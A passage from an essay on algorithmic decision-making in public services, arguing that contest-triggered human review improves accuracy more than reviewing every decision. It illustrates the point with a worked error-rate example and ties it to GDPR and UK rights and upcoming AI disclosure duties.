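Defenders of the present rules can reply that the rules have purposes besides accuracy. A person who has lost a benefit needs someone who can listen, explain the decision and change it. A named official or licensed physician, unlike software, also has a duty to answer for the result. These are reasons to require human review even if it leaves the error rate unchanged.

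The right to contest a decision may improve accuracy too, because the people who use it direct reviewers to the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. Half of the people it wronged contest the decision, as do 2% of the others, so reviewers see about 30 cases. If they catch 70% of the errors and wrongly override 2% of the correct decisions, they would fix seven errors and introduce fewer than one, raising accuracy from 98% to about 98.7%. Reviewing every decision at the same rates would lower accuracy. People who contest a decision can also supply facts that the algorithm never had.

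This supports the rights to human intervention in the GDPR and UK law better than it supports a rule that someone must approve every decision. It also depends on people knowing there is something to contest. From December 2027, organisations that use high-risk AI for listed purposes such as recruitment or benefits will have to tell the people affected. But a patient who learns that software helped choose who gets extra care still cannot know that healthier patients ranked higher.
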